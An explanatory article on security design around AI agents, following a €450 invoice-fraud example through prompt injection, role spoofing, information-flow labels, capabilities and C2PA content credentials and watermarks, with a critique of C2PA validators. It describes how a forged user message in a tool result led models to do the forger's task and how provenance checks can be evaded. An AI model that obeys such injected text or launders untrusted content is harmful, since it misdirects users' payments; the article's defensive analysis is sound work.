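# Protocol layers for AI systems: routing, promotion rules, provenance and signing

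## What a protocol layer decides, and the security ideas behind it

A protocol layer is the set of rules, checks and records around an AI model that govern what enters the model, what leaves it and what its outputs may cause. The model is usually a large language model, a program that computes a likely continuation of a given text. On its own it can only produce text. Software called the harness turns it into an agent, a system that acts. The harness assembles the model's input, keeps its memory and carries out its tool calls, which are structured requests such as "send this email" or "make this payment". The protocol layer sits in the harness and in the services the harness connects to.

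Nobody has standardised the layer as a whole. Engineers build it in pieces, as model routers, permission systems, signed manifests and audit logs. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reviewed about 80 sources on how agents prove what they are and what they may do, and found that no single standard covers even that part of the problem. The theory is more developed than the practice, because computer scientists worked out most of it in the 1970s and 1980s for multi-user operating systems.

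We will use one example throughout. A user asks an assistant to pay a supplier's invoice for €450. The invoice is attached to an email and shows a bank account ending in 4403. The body of the email contains an instruction for the assistant to use a different account, ending in 9127. The supplier may have changed banks, but it is more likely that a fraudster wrote the instruction.

### One stream of tokens

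Before a language model processes text, software splits the text into tokens, pieces about the length of a short word, and replaces each one with a number. The harness joins the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, stored notes, and any tool results into one continuous input. *Breaking the Illusion of Identity in LLM Tooling* (2026) describes this input as a buffer of fixed capacity. When the model's output contains a tool call, the harness runs it and appends the result to the buffer. So the fraudster's line ends up a few hundred tokens after the user's request, in the same format.

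The harness marks the boundaries between messages with a chat template, a formatting rule that gives each message a role such as "system", "user" or "assistant". The result is still what *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls "a single flat token sequence". Modern templates set off each message with special tokens that only the template can insert. If someone types the same characters into an email, the software breaks them up into ordinary text. The source of every message is therefore recoverable in principle. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* that even a very small network could identify it by finding the last special token and reading the role name that follows.

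Trained models do not reliably use the special tokens to identify a message's role. In ordinary training data, a short request almost always comes from the user and a block of structured data almost always comes from a tool, so a model that guesses the role from style and layout scores as well in training as one that follows the tokens. The difference shows only when someone forges the style. In one test, Edelman and colleagues placed a forged user message inside a tool result, and every model did the forger's task more than 95% of the time except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which did it 72.5% of the time. The test favoured the forger, since the forged task was as harmless as the real one and nothing in the request looked wrong, but a real attack, such as a line giving a supplier's new bank details, can look harmless too. Forging a user message in this way is a form of prompt injection, in which a model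 wrongly treats text from a document, web page or tool result as an instruction.

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, doubts that better training could fix prompt injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, he compares it with an older attack on databases, in which a visitor types a database command into a web form. Programmers fixed the underlying cause of that attack, because a database engine treats commands and data differently and can be made to keep them apart. A language model only predicts the next token and has no such distinction to enforce.

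Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, try to turn this doubt into a theorem. Take the internal representation of some piece of text, and compare how such representations are distributed when the text is trusted and when it is not. If the two cases are equally common, then even the best possible guesser of the source errs with probability

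error = ½ × (1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 when the two distributions coincide to 1 when they do not overlap at all. With a TV of 0.98 the guesser is wrong once in a hundred times, and an attacker who can keep rewording will look for that one time.

The formula is standard statistics, but the conclusion depends on the claim that the distributions overlap, and the argument for that claim is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Raw tokens clearly overlap, since the word "pay" has the same representation wherever it appears. Pant and colleagues assume that the overlap continues in the network's deeper layers, where representations also reflect context. The small network that Edelman and colleagues describe suggests that a model could, in principle, keep instructions and data apart. *ASIDE* (2025) tries to build in this separation by rotating the representations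 of data tokens so that they differ from those of instruction tokens from the start. It seems fairer to say that no one can currently guarantee the separation inside an ordinary model than to say that it is mathematically impossible.

For an engineer, the practical conclusion is much the same, because a model's tendency to follow a rule is not the guarantee a payment system needs. Pant and colleagues exempt from their theorem any design in which an external policy engine decides on tool calls, routing and memory writes. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion by studying access control in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources. They argue that a system prompt forbidding payments to unknown accounts does not enforce that rule, since enforcement requires independent software that can refuse the actions a model proposes. They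 acknowledge that training reduces the number of bad proposals, but it leaves no record of a decision that anyone could audit later.

The drawback of moving the rule outside is that software at the bank's end receives an amount, an account number and a credential, but has no access to what the user meant.

### Four decisions about the invoice

For the €450 payment, the harness first has to choose which model or component handles the request, which is called routing. It might pass the email to a small, cheap model that has no tools and can only return an amount and an account number, and leave the payment to another component. Or it might give the whole job to one large model with access to the bank. Routing usually depends on cost and quality, but here it also determines whether text by an unknown author reaches a component that can move money.

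The protocol layer also decides whose text is authoritative, meaning that the system may act on it as an instruction or rely on it as established. The principals, the parties whose authority this system recognises, are the user and the operator who runs the assistant. The supplier is not a principal, but the assistant cannot make the payment without facts that only the supplier can provide, above all the account number. A rule requiring the assistant to ignore the email would be safe but would leave the invoice unpaid.

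Promotion concerns what the system keeps. Suppose the assistant maintains a list of suppliers and their bank details, and it stores the fraudster's account ending in 9127. Next month's invoice arrives in an email with nothing suspicious in it, but the money goes to the fraudster again because the assistant takes the account number from the system's own trusted records. A promotion rule is the condition that the number must meet before it is added to those records.

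Attribution begins after the supplier complains that no money arrived. Somebody then has to find out whether the user approved that account, which model wrote the payment order, which version of the harness executed it and which email supplied the account number. This requires provenance, a record of where each piece of data or action came from and what changed it, and a way to show that nobody has since edited the record.

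Three of these choices (tool authorisation, policy routing and memory writes) are on Pant and colleagues' list of outputs through which a model exercises control. The people running the system need attribution to tell which of the other three went wrong, although it prevents nothing directly.

### What a signature establishes

Attribution relies on cryptography, as do parts of authority and promotion. The signed labels on photographs and AI-generated images use the same few general-purpose tools.

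A hash function turns a file of any length into a short value of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing one character flips about half of the bits. Nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same SHA-256 hash, so the hash can stand in for the file.

A digital signature combines the hash with a private key, a number only the signer holds, and anyone with the matching public key can check the result. In a toy example, the "hash" of an invoice is the remainder when the amount plus the last four digits of the account is divided by 33. For €450 and 4403, the sum is 4853 and the remainder is 2. RSA, one of the standard signature schemes, raises the hash to a secret power and again keeps the remainder. If the supplier's secret power is 7, then 2⁷ =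 128, which leaves 29 after division by 33. The supplier sends the invoice with the signature 29.

The recipient checks the signature, 29, with the public power, 3. Dividing 29³ = 24,389 by 33 leaves 2, which matches the hash of the invoice. If a fraudster changes 4403 on the invoice to 4408, the hash becomes 7 but the signature still yields 2, so the check fails. The fraudster would need the secret power to make a signature that matches the new hash.

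With numbers this small, anyone could work out the secret from the public values, which is why real RSA keys have 600 digits or more. The toy hash is also weak. An account ending in 4436 leaves the same remainder of 2, so the fraudster could substitute that account and the old signature would still be valid. Real hash functions are designed to make such matches impractical to find.

A valid signature shows only that someone who held a particular private key signed these particular bytes. In the invoice case, the supplier's signature covers the attachment but not the body of the email, so the fraudster doesn't need to alter the attachment. An assistant can correctly verify the invoice and then pay the account ending in 9127 because of an unsigned line in the body. If the harness requires a signature over the whole email, the fraudster can send his own email signed with his own key, and that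 signature will be valid for that key. Even a wholly genuine invoice may not be one the assistant should pay, because the supplier may have billed for goods that never arrived, or the user may have set a €400 limit that the invoice exceeds.

A certificate is a signed statement, normally from an organisation that both sides already trust, that a public key belongs to a named holder. The recipient still has to check that the name is the right one, because a fraudster who registers a domain name one letter away from the supplier's can get a valid certificate for it.

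An access token is a value that the assistant presents to the bank's service to show that some principal has granted the assistant certain rights. OAuth 2.0 is the widely deployed standard for issuing such tokens, and Otsuka and colleagues judge that it handles a single step of delegation well. However, the rights it conveys tend to be broad. Surapani and colleagues give the example of a token with the scope "email.send", which does not specify the recipient, the content or the task that called for an email. Similarly, a token that permits payments works equally well for the account ending in 9127 and the one ending in 4403. Many tokens also work for anyone who holds them. Some variants require the holder to prove control of a key, which makes a stolen token less useful but does not prevent an assistant from mistakenly using its own token to pay the wrong account.

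Attestation is a signed claim about a fact, such as which software is running on a machine or which test a model passed. SPIFFE, a framework for identifying running programs, examines properties of a process before issuing it a short-lived certificate. The bank could therefore demand evidence that the approved version of the assistant sent the payment order. But Otsuka and colleagues note that such a credential "authenticates the container and not the content", so the approved assistant would still pass this check with a fraudster's line in its buffer.

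A transparency log is a public record that people can check after the fact and to which the keeper can only add. The keeper hashes every entry, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single top value remains, which the keeper signs and publishes. Altering any old entry changes the top value. To show that one payment order is among a million entries, the keeper needs to supply only about 20 hashes, enough to recompute the top value from that entry. These checks work only if outsiders keep the published top values and compare them, since otherwise a dishonest keeper could show the auditor and the user different versions of the log. The log preserves false entries as well as true ones.

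### Labels that travel with data

All of these tools describe a single object, such as a file, key or process, at one moment. It is harder to decide how to treat the result when an assistant combines a trusted request with an untrusted email. Denning (1976) worked out a general answer in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*. She was concerned with secrecy in systems where a user without clearance must not learn the contents of a classified file, even through a chain of programs that each behave properly.

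Her model attaches a security class to every object that holds information, and adds two things. One is an operator, written ⊕, that gives the class of a result computed from several inputs. The other is a relation, written →, that lists which class may flow into which. If a program computes a value from objects a and b and stores it in c, the step is permitted only when

class(a) ⊕ class(b) → class(c).

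Denning's example uses medical, financial and criminal records. A report that combines medical and financial data may go only into a file cleared for both. She then shows that the classes must form a lattice, a partial order in which any two classes have a lowest class above both. This is largely because the rules must be consistent. If data may flow from A to B and from B to C, it must also be allowed to flow from A to C, or two permitted steps would add up to a forbidden one. This is very useful in practice, because when every step follows the rule, so does every sequence of steps. An enforcement mechanism can therefore check each operation as it comes, without analysing the whole program in advance.

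Denning also noticed that information moves without anyone copying it. Consider the instruction "if a = 0 then b := 0", where b starts out as something other than zero. Whoever looks at b afterwards knows whether a was zero, and this holds even when the assignment never ran. She called this an implicit flow. She described a proposal by Fenton, the Data Mark Machine, that deals with it by putting a label on the program's current position as well as on its data: once the program branches on a secret value, everything it writes inside that branch counts as at least that secret. Agents run into this all the time. An assistant that reads "payment overdue, act today" and therefore skips its usual confirmation has copied nothing from the email into the payment order. The email has shaped the action all the same. (Denning set aside what she called covert channels, such as a program's effect on the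 load of the machine, and most later systems do likewise.)

A year later Kenneth Biba, at the MITRE Corporation, turned the scheme upside down to protect integrity, meaning that data has not suffered improper changes. A secret must not flow down to people without clearance. A doubtful value must not flow up into things that others rely on. His levels rank data by how much damage an unauthorised modification could do, and rank programs by how far their users can be trusted. The rule that agent designers now borrow most often is a single line:

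integrity(result) = min(integrity(input 1), …, integrity(input n)).

A result is only as trustworthy as its least trustworthy input. If an assistant composes a payment order from a user's request with a high integrity label and an email with a low one, the order gets a low label, however careful its wording.

Biba offered more than one policy for enforcing this, and their faults carry over to agents almost unchanged. Under strict integrity, a program may not read anything below its own level or write to anything above it. An assistant with access to the bank could then never open the email. Under the low-water mark policy, the program may read anything, but its own level drops to that of the lowest thing it has read. The assistant could open the email, but would then lose the ability to make payments. Biba recognised that, because the level never rises again, a program can lock itself out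 of files it needs and has to be restarted to regain access. The more relaxed ring policy fixes the levels, lets a program read anything, and forbids only writing upwards, so the program must check incoming data itself. That describes fairly well an agent with no protocol layer around it, where the language model is responsible for checking the email.

Modern advice is surprisingly close to the old policies. David C recommends as "attractively simple" an idea from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under it, a model's privileges drop to those of whichever party's text it is processing. This is the low-water mark policy applied to models, and the same objection applies, because an assistant whose privileges fall to those of a random sender is safe but cannot do tasks such as paying invoices.

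So the system needs a way to raise labels again. Security researchers call this endorsement. An authorized principal raises the label of one particular item after a check. The counterpart for secrets is declassification. Endorsement is a deliberate exception to the minimum rule, and the system's security depends on how narrowly it grants such exceptions. For the invoice, the harness might compare the account number with the one on earlier invoices that the supplier acknowledged as paid, or an employee might telephone the supplier at the number in the signed contract.

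The check has to rest on something the fraudster could not have written. Calling the telephone number given in the email doesn't meet this requirement. Neither does asking a second model whether the email looks genuine, because the model's answer depends on the same email and, by Biba's formula, inherits the email's low label. Removing content's untrusted label in this way, through a summary or an apparent confirmation, is called laundering.

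Integrity also requires some trust in the program itself, a difficulty that secrecy lacks. Purdue University's *Integrity*, a lecture on Biba's model, notes that a program cannot leak a secret it has never read, but it can introduce bad data without having read any. A language model, for example, can garble a digit of the account number even in a conversation with no attacker. The minimum rule catches this only if the model counts as one of the inputs and has its own label.

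### The confused deputy

Labels track data, while another line of work tracked authority. Its best-known case comes from Hardy's 1988 article *The Confused Deputy*, which tells "a nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could ask a compiler, a program that translates source code into something a machine can run, to write optional debugging output to a file of their choice. According to UT Austin's lecture notes, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, the compiler also kept a billing file up to date, so the system gave it permission to write to that file. Ordinary users had no such permission. When a user named the billing file as the place for debugging output, the operating system checked whether the compiler was allowed to write there, found that it was, and let it overwrite the bills.

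Every check in the story gave the right answer. The compiler, the "confused deputy", was not malicious. It had both the user's authority and its own, and nothing showed which it was supposed to use when it opened the file.

The invoice case closely matches this pattern. The fraudster cannot draw on the user's bank account, but the assistant can. The fraudster supplies the name of a destination, as the Tymshare user did, the assistant uses authority that it holds for the user's purposes, and the bank receives a valid credential. Surapani and colleagues describe a similar case in which a user asks an agent only to summarize the invoices in an inbox, and a message in the inbox asks for a payment. The main agent passes this request to a finance agent without the restriction to reading, and the finance agent's credential is valid. The payment service can verify the caller's identity but cannot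 detect that an email prompted the payment.

Hardy subtitled his article "or why capabilities might have been invented". A capability is an unforgeable reference that both names a thing and carries the right to use it. Habitat Chronicles (2017), a blog that introduces the subject, traces the idea to a 1966 paper by Dennis and Van Horn. In a capability system, the Tymshare user would have had to give the compiler a capability for the debugging file instead of typing a file name, and the compiler would have written only through that capability. He held no capability for the billing file, so he could not have passed one to the compiler, and the confusion could not have arisen.

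Capabilities also suit delegation, the passing of some of a principal's authority to an agent and onward from there, because a holder can weaken a capability before giving it away. This is attenuation: authority may shrink as it passes along, and may never grow. Tokens known as Macaroons enforce it with hashes. The bank starts with a secret key and computes a first value from the key and the token's identifier. Each restriction that a holder adds goes through a further hash that uses the previous value as its key:

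value₁ = H(value₀, "at most €450"), value₂ = H(value₁, "once, before 18:00").

The holder passes on the restrictions and value₂, but not the earlier values. The bank knows the original key, so it can recompute the whole chain and compare the result with value₂. A recipient can add a third restriction without asking anybody, but removing one would require running the hash backwards, which nobody can do. Surapani and colleagues add the condition that the restrictions must be meaningful to the service that checks them. For example, a bank can enforce "at most €450" but not "only if the invoice is genuine".

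A capability would have prevented the €450 loss only if it had specified the correct account before the assistant opened the email. A capability for "one payment of €450 to the account ending in 4403" would have stopped the fraud, but one for "one payment of €450 to a supplier" would not. Users normally just say "pay the invoice", as this one did, and the account number was in the untrusted email. Hardy's user named a specific file, whereas an agent's user names a goal and the details come from documents. Surapani and colleagues call the gap between the goal and those details semantic, and they found no framework that enforces capability discipline all the way from the human to the final tool.

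David C goes further, arguing that programmers can fix a classical confused deputy but that a language model is an "inherently confusable deputy", so some risk remains whatever they do. In his view, a language model may therefore be unsuitable for a system that cannot tolerate that risk. This is a fair description of the model, but it is less clearly true of a whole system in which the account number reaches the bank by a path the model does not control.

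### Two graphs that meet at the tool call

Denning and Biba tracked information and Hardy tracked authority, but securing an agent requires tracking both. Surapani and colleagues propose recording them in separate graphs. The delegation graph records who gave authority to whom. In the invoice case, it runs from the user to the assistant, within limits the operator has set, perhaps on to a second agent for finance, and then to the bank's payment service. In a well-built system, the authority narrows at each step. The provenance graph records where content came from and where it went. Here it runs from the supplier's books to the attached invoice, from an unknown author to the body of the email, and from the invoice and email into the assistant's buffer.

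Some things, such as the inbox, appear in both graphs. The inbox is a resource the assistant needs permission to open, and also a source of text written by strangers. A permission system that checks only delegation will treat the inbox as safe once the user has granted access, and many agents are compromised this way.

The two graphs meet at the tool call. When the assistant proposes the payment, Surapani and colleagues would have the system check both at once. The delegation graph shows whether anyone with the right to do so has granted such a payment. The provenance graph shows whether the text that prompted it came from a source entitled to draw on that grant. For the payment that the fraudster wants, the harness would find something like this:

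| Part of the tool call | Value | Delegation graph | Provenance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | make a payment | the user granted it | the user's request |
| Amount | €450 | within the grant | the user's request, and the signed invoice agrees |
| Account | ending in 9127 | the grant leaves it open | an unsigned line in an email |

Two of the rows raise no problem. The last one passes the delegation check but fails the provenance check, and the sensible responses are to refuse, to use the account on file, or to show the user where the number came from and ask. The opposite failure is also possible. If an employee personally types in a payment of €4,500 and her employer caps her at €1,000, she lacks the authority to make the payment even though its provenance is sound.

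Filling in the last column is the difficult part. The harness can label the email when it arrives and inspect the tool call when it leaves, but everything in between passes through the model, and the model's output doesn't show which input produced which digit. If Biba's formula is applied strictly, every word the assistant writes after opening the email gets the email's low label, including the user's €450. To label values more finely, the harness has to carry them and their labels separately, outside the token stream.

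## Signed labels and watermarks on generated content, from 2021

Makers of cameras, editing software and image generators also want a picture's record of origin to stay attached while other programs copy and change the file. In 2021 a group of companies founded the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry standards body that the Linux Foundation now hosts. Its standard defines the Content Credential, a signed record that travels with a media file and lists what made the file and what happened to it afterwards. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) lists version 2.4, released in April 2026, as the current one. The standard covers photographs, video (including live streams), audio, PDFs and common office documents.

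People cannot reliably identify AI-generated images by eye. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a Microsoft study in which participants correctly identified AI-generated images only 62% of the time. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an older experiment in which people did little better than chance at telling synthetic faces from real ones, and rated the synthetic ones as more trustworthy. Current generators also render text well enough to help people counterfeit notices, receipts and invoices.

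Suppose the fraudster from the invoice example adds a second attachment, a picture of a letter on the supplier's letterhead confirming that the supplier now uses the account ending in 9127. He made the picture with a commercial image generator that supports Content Credentials.

### Building and checking a credential

When the image generator saves the picture, it writes a set of assertions, which are statements about the file. C2PA (2025) lists 20 standard types, and companies can add their own. Every credential must contain an actions assertion and a hard binding. The actions assertion records what the signer did to the file, in this case "created", and includes a field showing that an AI system did it. The hard binding contains a hash of the file, so the credential matches only this picture.

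The hash can't cover every byte, because the credential normally sits inside the file and would have to contain a hash of itself. The software therefore skips the bytes that hold the credential. The standard also allows it to skip others, such as a photograph's location data, so that someone can remove them later for privacy.

Next comes the claim, a short structure that refers to every assertion by its hash. The software signs the claim with a private key. C2PA compares the result to a Merkle tree, the structure of hashed hashes that transparency logs use:

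file → hash in an assertion → hash in the claim → signature.

If the fraudster changes a digit in the letter, the file no longer matches the hard binding. If he deletes the statement that an AI system made the picture, the assertion no longer matches the claim, and if he then changes the claim to match, the signature fails. C2PA calls the package of assertions, claim and signature a manifest, and "Content Credential" is a friendlier name for it.

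The signing key belongs to a product, such as a camera or an image generator, and the person using it stays anonymous. C2PA left human identity out of the core standard to protect privacy, but an extension lets people be named if they want to be. The credential on the letter can show that a certain company's generator produced the letter, but not who typed the prompt.

Anyone can make a key pair and sign a manifest, so a checker also needs to know which signers to trust. C2PA keeps a trust list of certificate authorities, the organisations that issue certificates to signing products. A credential is "valid" if its hashes and signature check out, and "trusted" if the signer's certificate also traces back to an authority on the list. A fraudster could invent a camera company, sign a forged letter as a photograph and get a valid credential, but not a trusted one. A validator that showed people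 only the word "valid" would help the fraudster deceive them.

Certificates expire, and a signature alone doesn't show whether it was made before or after its certificate expired. The signing software can therefore send the signature to a time stamp authority, which returns a signed statement that the signature existed at that moment. A camera with no internet connection can have the time stamp added later, as long as its certificate is still current. C2PA also recommends storing evidence that the issuer had not revoked the certificate, as an issuer would if, for instance, somebody stole the key.

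Editing adds a new manifest and keeps the old ones. If the fraudster pastes the supplier's real logo onto the letter in an editor that supports manifests, the editor records the letter as a "parent" ingredient and the logo as a "component". (A prompt given to an image generator can appear as an "input".) The manifests record the picture's history, but a later checker can fully verify only the newest one, because the original letter is no longer there and nobody can recompute its hash. The editor checks each ingredient when adding it and records the result, and later checkers have to rely on that record.

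The record can also have gaps, since someone may crop the picture in a program that ignores the standard and leaves no entry. C2PA's position is that the next signer implicitly vouches for the missing step, and that people can still trust the file if they trust that signer. Biba's minimum rule would lower the file's integrity level because of the unrecorded step, but in a Content Credential the last signer endorses everything that came before. This is reasonable for a news agency with careful editors, but an endorsement from an editing app that signs whatever its users export gives much less reason to trust the file. The trust list does not distinguish between these two kinds of signer.

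Under the C2PA specification (2026), a validator first finds the newest manifest and its claim, then checks the signature, the time stamp and the revocation information. After that, it checks the assertions, the ingredients and finally the content of the file.

A letter that passes every check may still be fraudulent. C2PA states explicitly that a credential does not judge whether the content is true. An "AI-generated" label doesn't prove fraud either, since an honest supplier might use the same generator to design a letterhead. Wu and colleagues describe a similar case, a fabricated payment screenshot, where the loss occurs because an accounting team accepts the picture instead of checking the transaction records. They also warn against counting pictures as independent evidence. A generator can produce a letter, a bank statement and a stamped receipt from the same reference images, so their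 agreement with one another is very weak evidence that they are authentic.

### Marks inside the content

The fraudster can evade the check without forging anything by taking a screenshot of the letter. The screenshot is a new file with the same picture but no manifest, so there is nothing to verify. Wu and colleagues add that converting the file also removes the manifest, and so does re-encoding by platforms when users upload pictures.

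Watermarks such as Google's SynthID put a signal into the content itself that people do not notice but a matching detector can find. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (Susser, Thickstun and Vidan, 2026) describes AI watermarks and digital signatures as functional opposites. A signature should break when anyone alters the document, while a watermark should still be detectable after considerable alteration. AI watermarks also differ in purpose from the traditional watermark on a banknote, which has to be hard to forge because it shows that the note is genuine. An AI watermark marks content as synthetic, so people with a motive to tamper mostly want to remove it.

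Pictures and sound have a lot of room for hidden signals, but text is harder to watermark because a reader sees every word. Older methods swapped words for synonyms after the text was finished, which could alter the meaning. Newer methods add the signal while the model is choosing its tokens. One simple scheme uses a secret key and the preceding words to divide the vocabulary into green and red halves before each choice. Where several tokens would do equally well, the generator favors the green ones. The result looks like ordinary prose to a reader without the key, but a detector with the key can check for the watermark by counting green tokens.

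In unmarked text, about half the tokens are green by chance. Suppose, for illustration, that the watermark raises this to 65%. A 20-token sentence would then contain about 13 green tokens. Unmarked sentences of that length have at least 13 about 13% of the time, so the count is only weak evidence of a watermark. A 200-token passage would contain about 130 green tokens, and fewer than one in 50,000 unmarked passages of that length have that many.

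Biasing a generator's choices to embed a watermark works only where the generator has a choice. Susser and colleagues explain that the strength of a watermark depends on entropy, roughly how unpredictable the next piece of output is. Stories take a watermark better than computer code, where the next token is often the only correct one. An invoice would also be hard to watermark, because details such as account numbers must be exact. Some newer schemes provably produce marked text that no one without the key can distinguish from unmarked text, so the quality need not suffer.

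The detector outputs a p-value, the probability of seeing so strong a signal in content without the watermark. This is easy to misread as the probability that a person wrote the text. If a preprint server scans 10,000 papers, of which 100 carry a watermark, a detector that catches 90% of marked papers and wrongly flags 1% of the others will flag 90 marked papers and 99 unmarked ones. More than half of the flagged papers would therefore have no watermark.

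The same scan gives a good estimate of how common marked papers are. If *s* is their share of the total, then

0.9 × *s* + 0.01 × (1 − *s*) = 189 / 10,000,

which gives *s* = 1%, the correct answer. Susser and colleagues build their main proposal on this difference. They would use watermarks as epidemiologists use wastewater testing, to measure how much synthetic content has entered a music service or a preprint archive, and would not rely on them to convict a particular song or paper. The arithmetic supports them, with the reservation that the method counts only content from companies that apply a watermark. People who want to avoid the count can run an open-weight model, one whose files anybody can download, on their own machine. Wu and colleagues list several image generators of this kind, including Alibaba's Qwen-Image 2.1.

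### Finding a lost manifest

A watermark can hold very little data, perhaps an identifier, while a manifest can hold a full history but is easily lost. C2PA combines the two in a system called a durable Content Credential. Before publication, the generator stores a copy of the manifest in an online repository and hides a reference to it in the pixels. Adobe's *CAI Soft binding resolution API* implements the recovery for a watermark named TrustMark. A program extracts the identifier from the picture and uses it to retrieve the matching manifests from the repository. This could reconnect the fraudster's screenshot to the statement that an AI system made the image.

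Fingerprinting uses the same repository without hiding anything in the content. Software computes a value from the pixels or the sound wave and looks for close matches, much as a music app recognises a song from a few seconds of it. C2PA concedes that people can strip metadata, that they can defeat or spoof watermarks, and that fingerprints can produce wrong matches.

A recovered manifest is also more weakly linked to the picture than an embedded one. A screenshot's bytes differ from the original's, so the hard binding can't match, and the only link is the watermark or fingerprint, which C2PA calls a soft binding. If someone copied the identifier from a real news photograph into a fake, the repository would return a genuine manifest, signed by the news agency, for the wrong picture. Manifests often include a thumbnail, and comparing it with the picture would expose a crude swap.

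Large companies increasingly apply both signed labels and watermarks. Wu and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT Image 2.5 carries C2PA credentials and Google's SynthID. Susser and colleagues note a concern that the two can contradict each other. An editor might open a watermarked picture that has lost its manifest, crop it and sign a new manifest that records only the crop. The watermark then identifies the picture as AI-made, but the manifest contains no record of AI use. A platform that reads only one of the two cannot detect the contradiction.

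### Reading a missing label

Most people who see these labels will see them on an online platform. C2PA names LinkedIn and YouTube among the platforms that display them. Once some pictures in a feed have labels, viewers have to decide how to interpret the pictures without them.

Suppose that half of all images are AI-made, that 30% of those keep their label, and that no other image has one. These numbers are invented. Out of 1,000 images, 500 come from a generator, and 150 of those still have the label. That leaves 850 images without one, of which 350 are AI-made. So

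P(AI-made, given no label) = 0.35 / 0.85 ≈ 41%.

Before looking for a label, the viewer should have put the chance that the image was AI-generated at 50%. The missing label lowers that to 41%. A viewer who has learned that "AI pictures have labels" and takes unlabelled ones for photographs will be wrong about two in five of them, and may well be worse off than before labels were introduced. If 90% of AI images kept their label, the chance would fall to 9%, and the same habit would work quite well.

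Cameras can sign photographs too, which changes the calculation. If 30% of genuine photographs also had credentials, an image with none would be AI-made with probability 0.35/0.70, or 50%, and the missing credentials would carry no information. If 80% had them, the probability would be 0.35/0.45, about 78%, and viewers would be right to suspect anything unsigned. Susser and colleagues argue that removing metadata becomes unattractive only in a case like the second, where genuine content routinely carries credentials. That requires platforms to preserve the data and people to mostly cooperate.

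C2PA gives two answers on whether to distrust media without credentials. In its explainer for the public, it answers "Maybe" and adds that nobody should assume anything from their absence alone. In its deployment guidance for organisations, it recommends treating such content "cautiously". Both can be right, depending on what share of photographs and what share of AI images arrive with their credentials intact, but a viewer scrolling through a feed doesn't know those shares.

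### The 2026 critique of C2PA

*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) argues that a credential can pass the checks when it should not. The team includes researchers from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, and one from the US National Security Agency, and presents its work as the first comprehensive independent security analysis of C2PA. They tested validators and analysed the core protocols with formal methods, which check mathematically whether a design can reach a state it is supposed to rule out. They conclude that versions 2.2 to 2.4 do not achieve even the two things the specifications promise: that a validator will detect tampering with the credential and with the protected parts of the file.

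The most serious finding is that validation tools may fail to report that a certificate has been revoked. The photographer Adam Horshack showed that he could get a Nikon Z6 III camera to sign an AI-made image, and Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, Adobe's inspection tool still reported the signature on such an image as valid. Another validator, Verifieddit, reported it as invalid, but neither tool mentioned the revocation. Both conform to the standard, because it makes the revocation check optional.

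C2PA had explained its approach to certificates some months earlier, in September 2025. It recommends that signing software fetch proof that a certificate is in good standing and store it in the manifest, but says this can't be compulsory because devices are sometimes offline. That is a fair reason to be lenient with a camera in the field, but not with a validator running on a website, and a forger with a revoked key will leave the proof out. Golaszewski and colleagues seem to me to have much the stronger argument, since every other check relies on whoever holds the key being honest.

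An attacker can also remove the time stamp and attach another, because the stamp covers the signature but nothing in the signed data refers back to the stamp. Golaszewski and colleagues did this, and the validators displayed the new date without warning that it might not be the original. An honest time stamp authority will certify only the present moment, so the attack should mainly make a picture look newer than it is. That would still help someone pass off an old photograph as evidence of a recent event.

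Golaszewski and colleagues also changed the location in a picture from a Google Pixel 10 Pro. The phone put its GPS data in bytes that the hash skips, and a conforming validator displayed the false location without a warning. The exemption was meant to protect privacy. They propose using additional signatures for that purpose, so that an owner could remove the location but nobody could replace it undetected.

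The specification partly explains the contradictory verdicts. C2PA's *Content Credentials*, version 2.3, requires a validator to support only one version of the standard. The validator may ignore any element it doesn't support and process the rest, so two validators can both follow the specification and reach different results about the same file. Version 2.3 added a field where the signing software can state which version it used, but the field is optional.

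Older signed files can also stop validating. A picture from a pilot project of the Arizona Secretary of State passed validation in January 2025 and failed a year later, although nobody had changed it. US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months. In a presentation for the press standards body IPTC, Quinn (2025) described a more lenient arrangement for certificates on C2PA's interim trust list, which C2PA planned to freeze on 1 January 2026. Content signed while such a certificate was current would always count as valid under the older trust model. The Arizona case shows that archives still depend on how current validators behave, regardless of such plans.

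C2PA's general defence in 2025 was that it uses proven technology. Browsers and PDF signatures have used the same kind of certificate for decades, and C2PA distinguished faults in its specifications from faults in products that implement them badly. Golaszewski and colleagues accept that the cryptography is sound but attribute the failures to how the specifications combine its parts. The optional revocation check and the detachable time stamp support this view, because both are part of the design. The researchers acknowledge that version 2.3 and the Pixel 10 Pro include some of their suggestions, but found that version 2.4 addressed none of their concerns. They advise against using C2PA for now in high-stakes settings such as financial disclosures and legal evidence. The same advice surely applies to a supplier's change of bank details.

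### Who gets to sign

A product needs a certificate from an authority on C2PA's list to earn "trusted" status, which gives C2PA considerable power over whose pictures appear trustworthy. To get a product certified, a company must sign a legal agreement and submit evidence that the product meets the requirements. The programme opened in June 2025. By 14 May 2026, 54 products from 31 companies had passed, more than 120 other companies had expressed interest, and C2PA was warning buyers about a queue.

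C2PA replies that the programme is open to everyone, that the standard is royalty-free, and that it does not intend to create a two-tier media system. It may create one anyway. A witness with an old phone, or a small developer still in the queue, produces files that are unsigned or merely "valid", and those files look worse as trusted credentials become more common. This is the 78% case from the calculation above. Golaszewski and colleagues make the opposite complaint, also with some force, that certification relies largely on what companies report about themselves and involves no examination of source code. A slow certification process can still approve products that fail to check for revoked keys.

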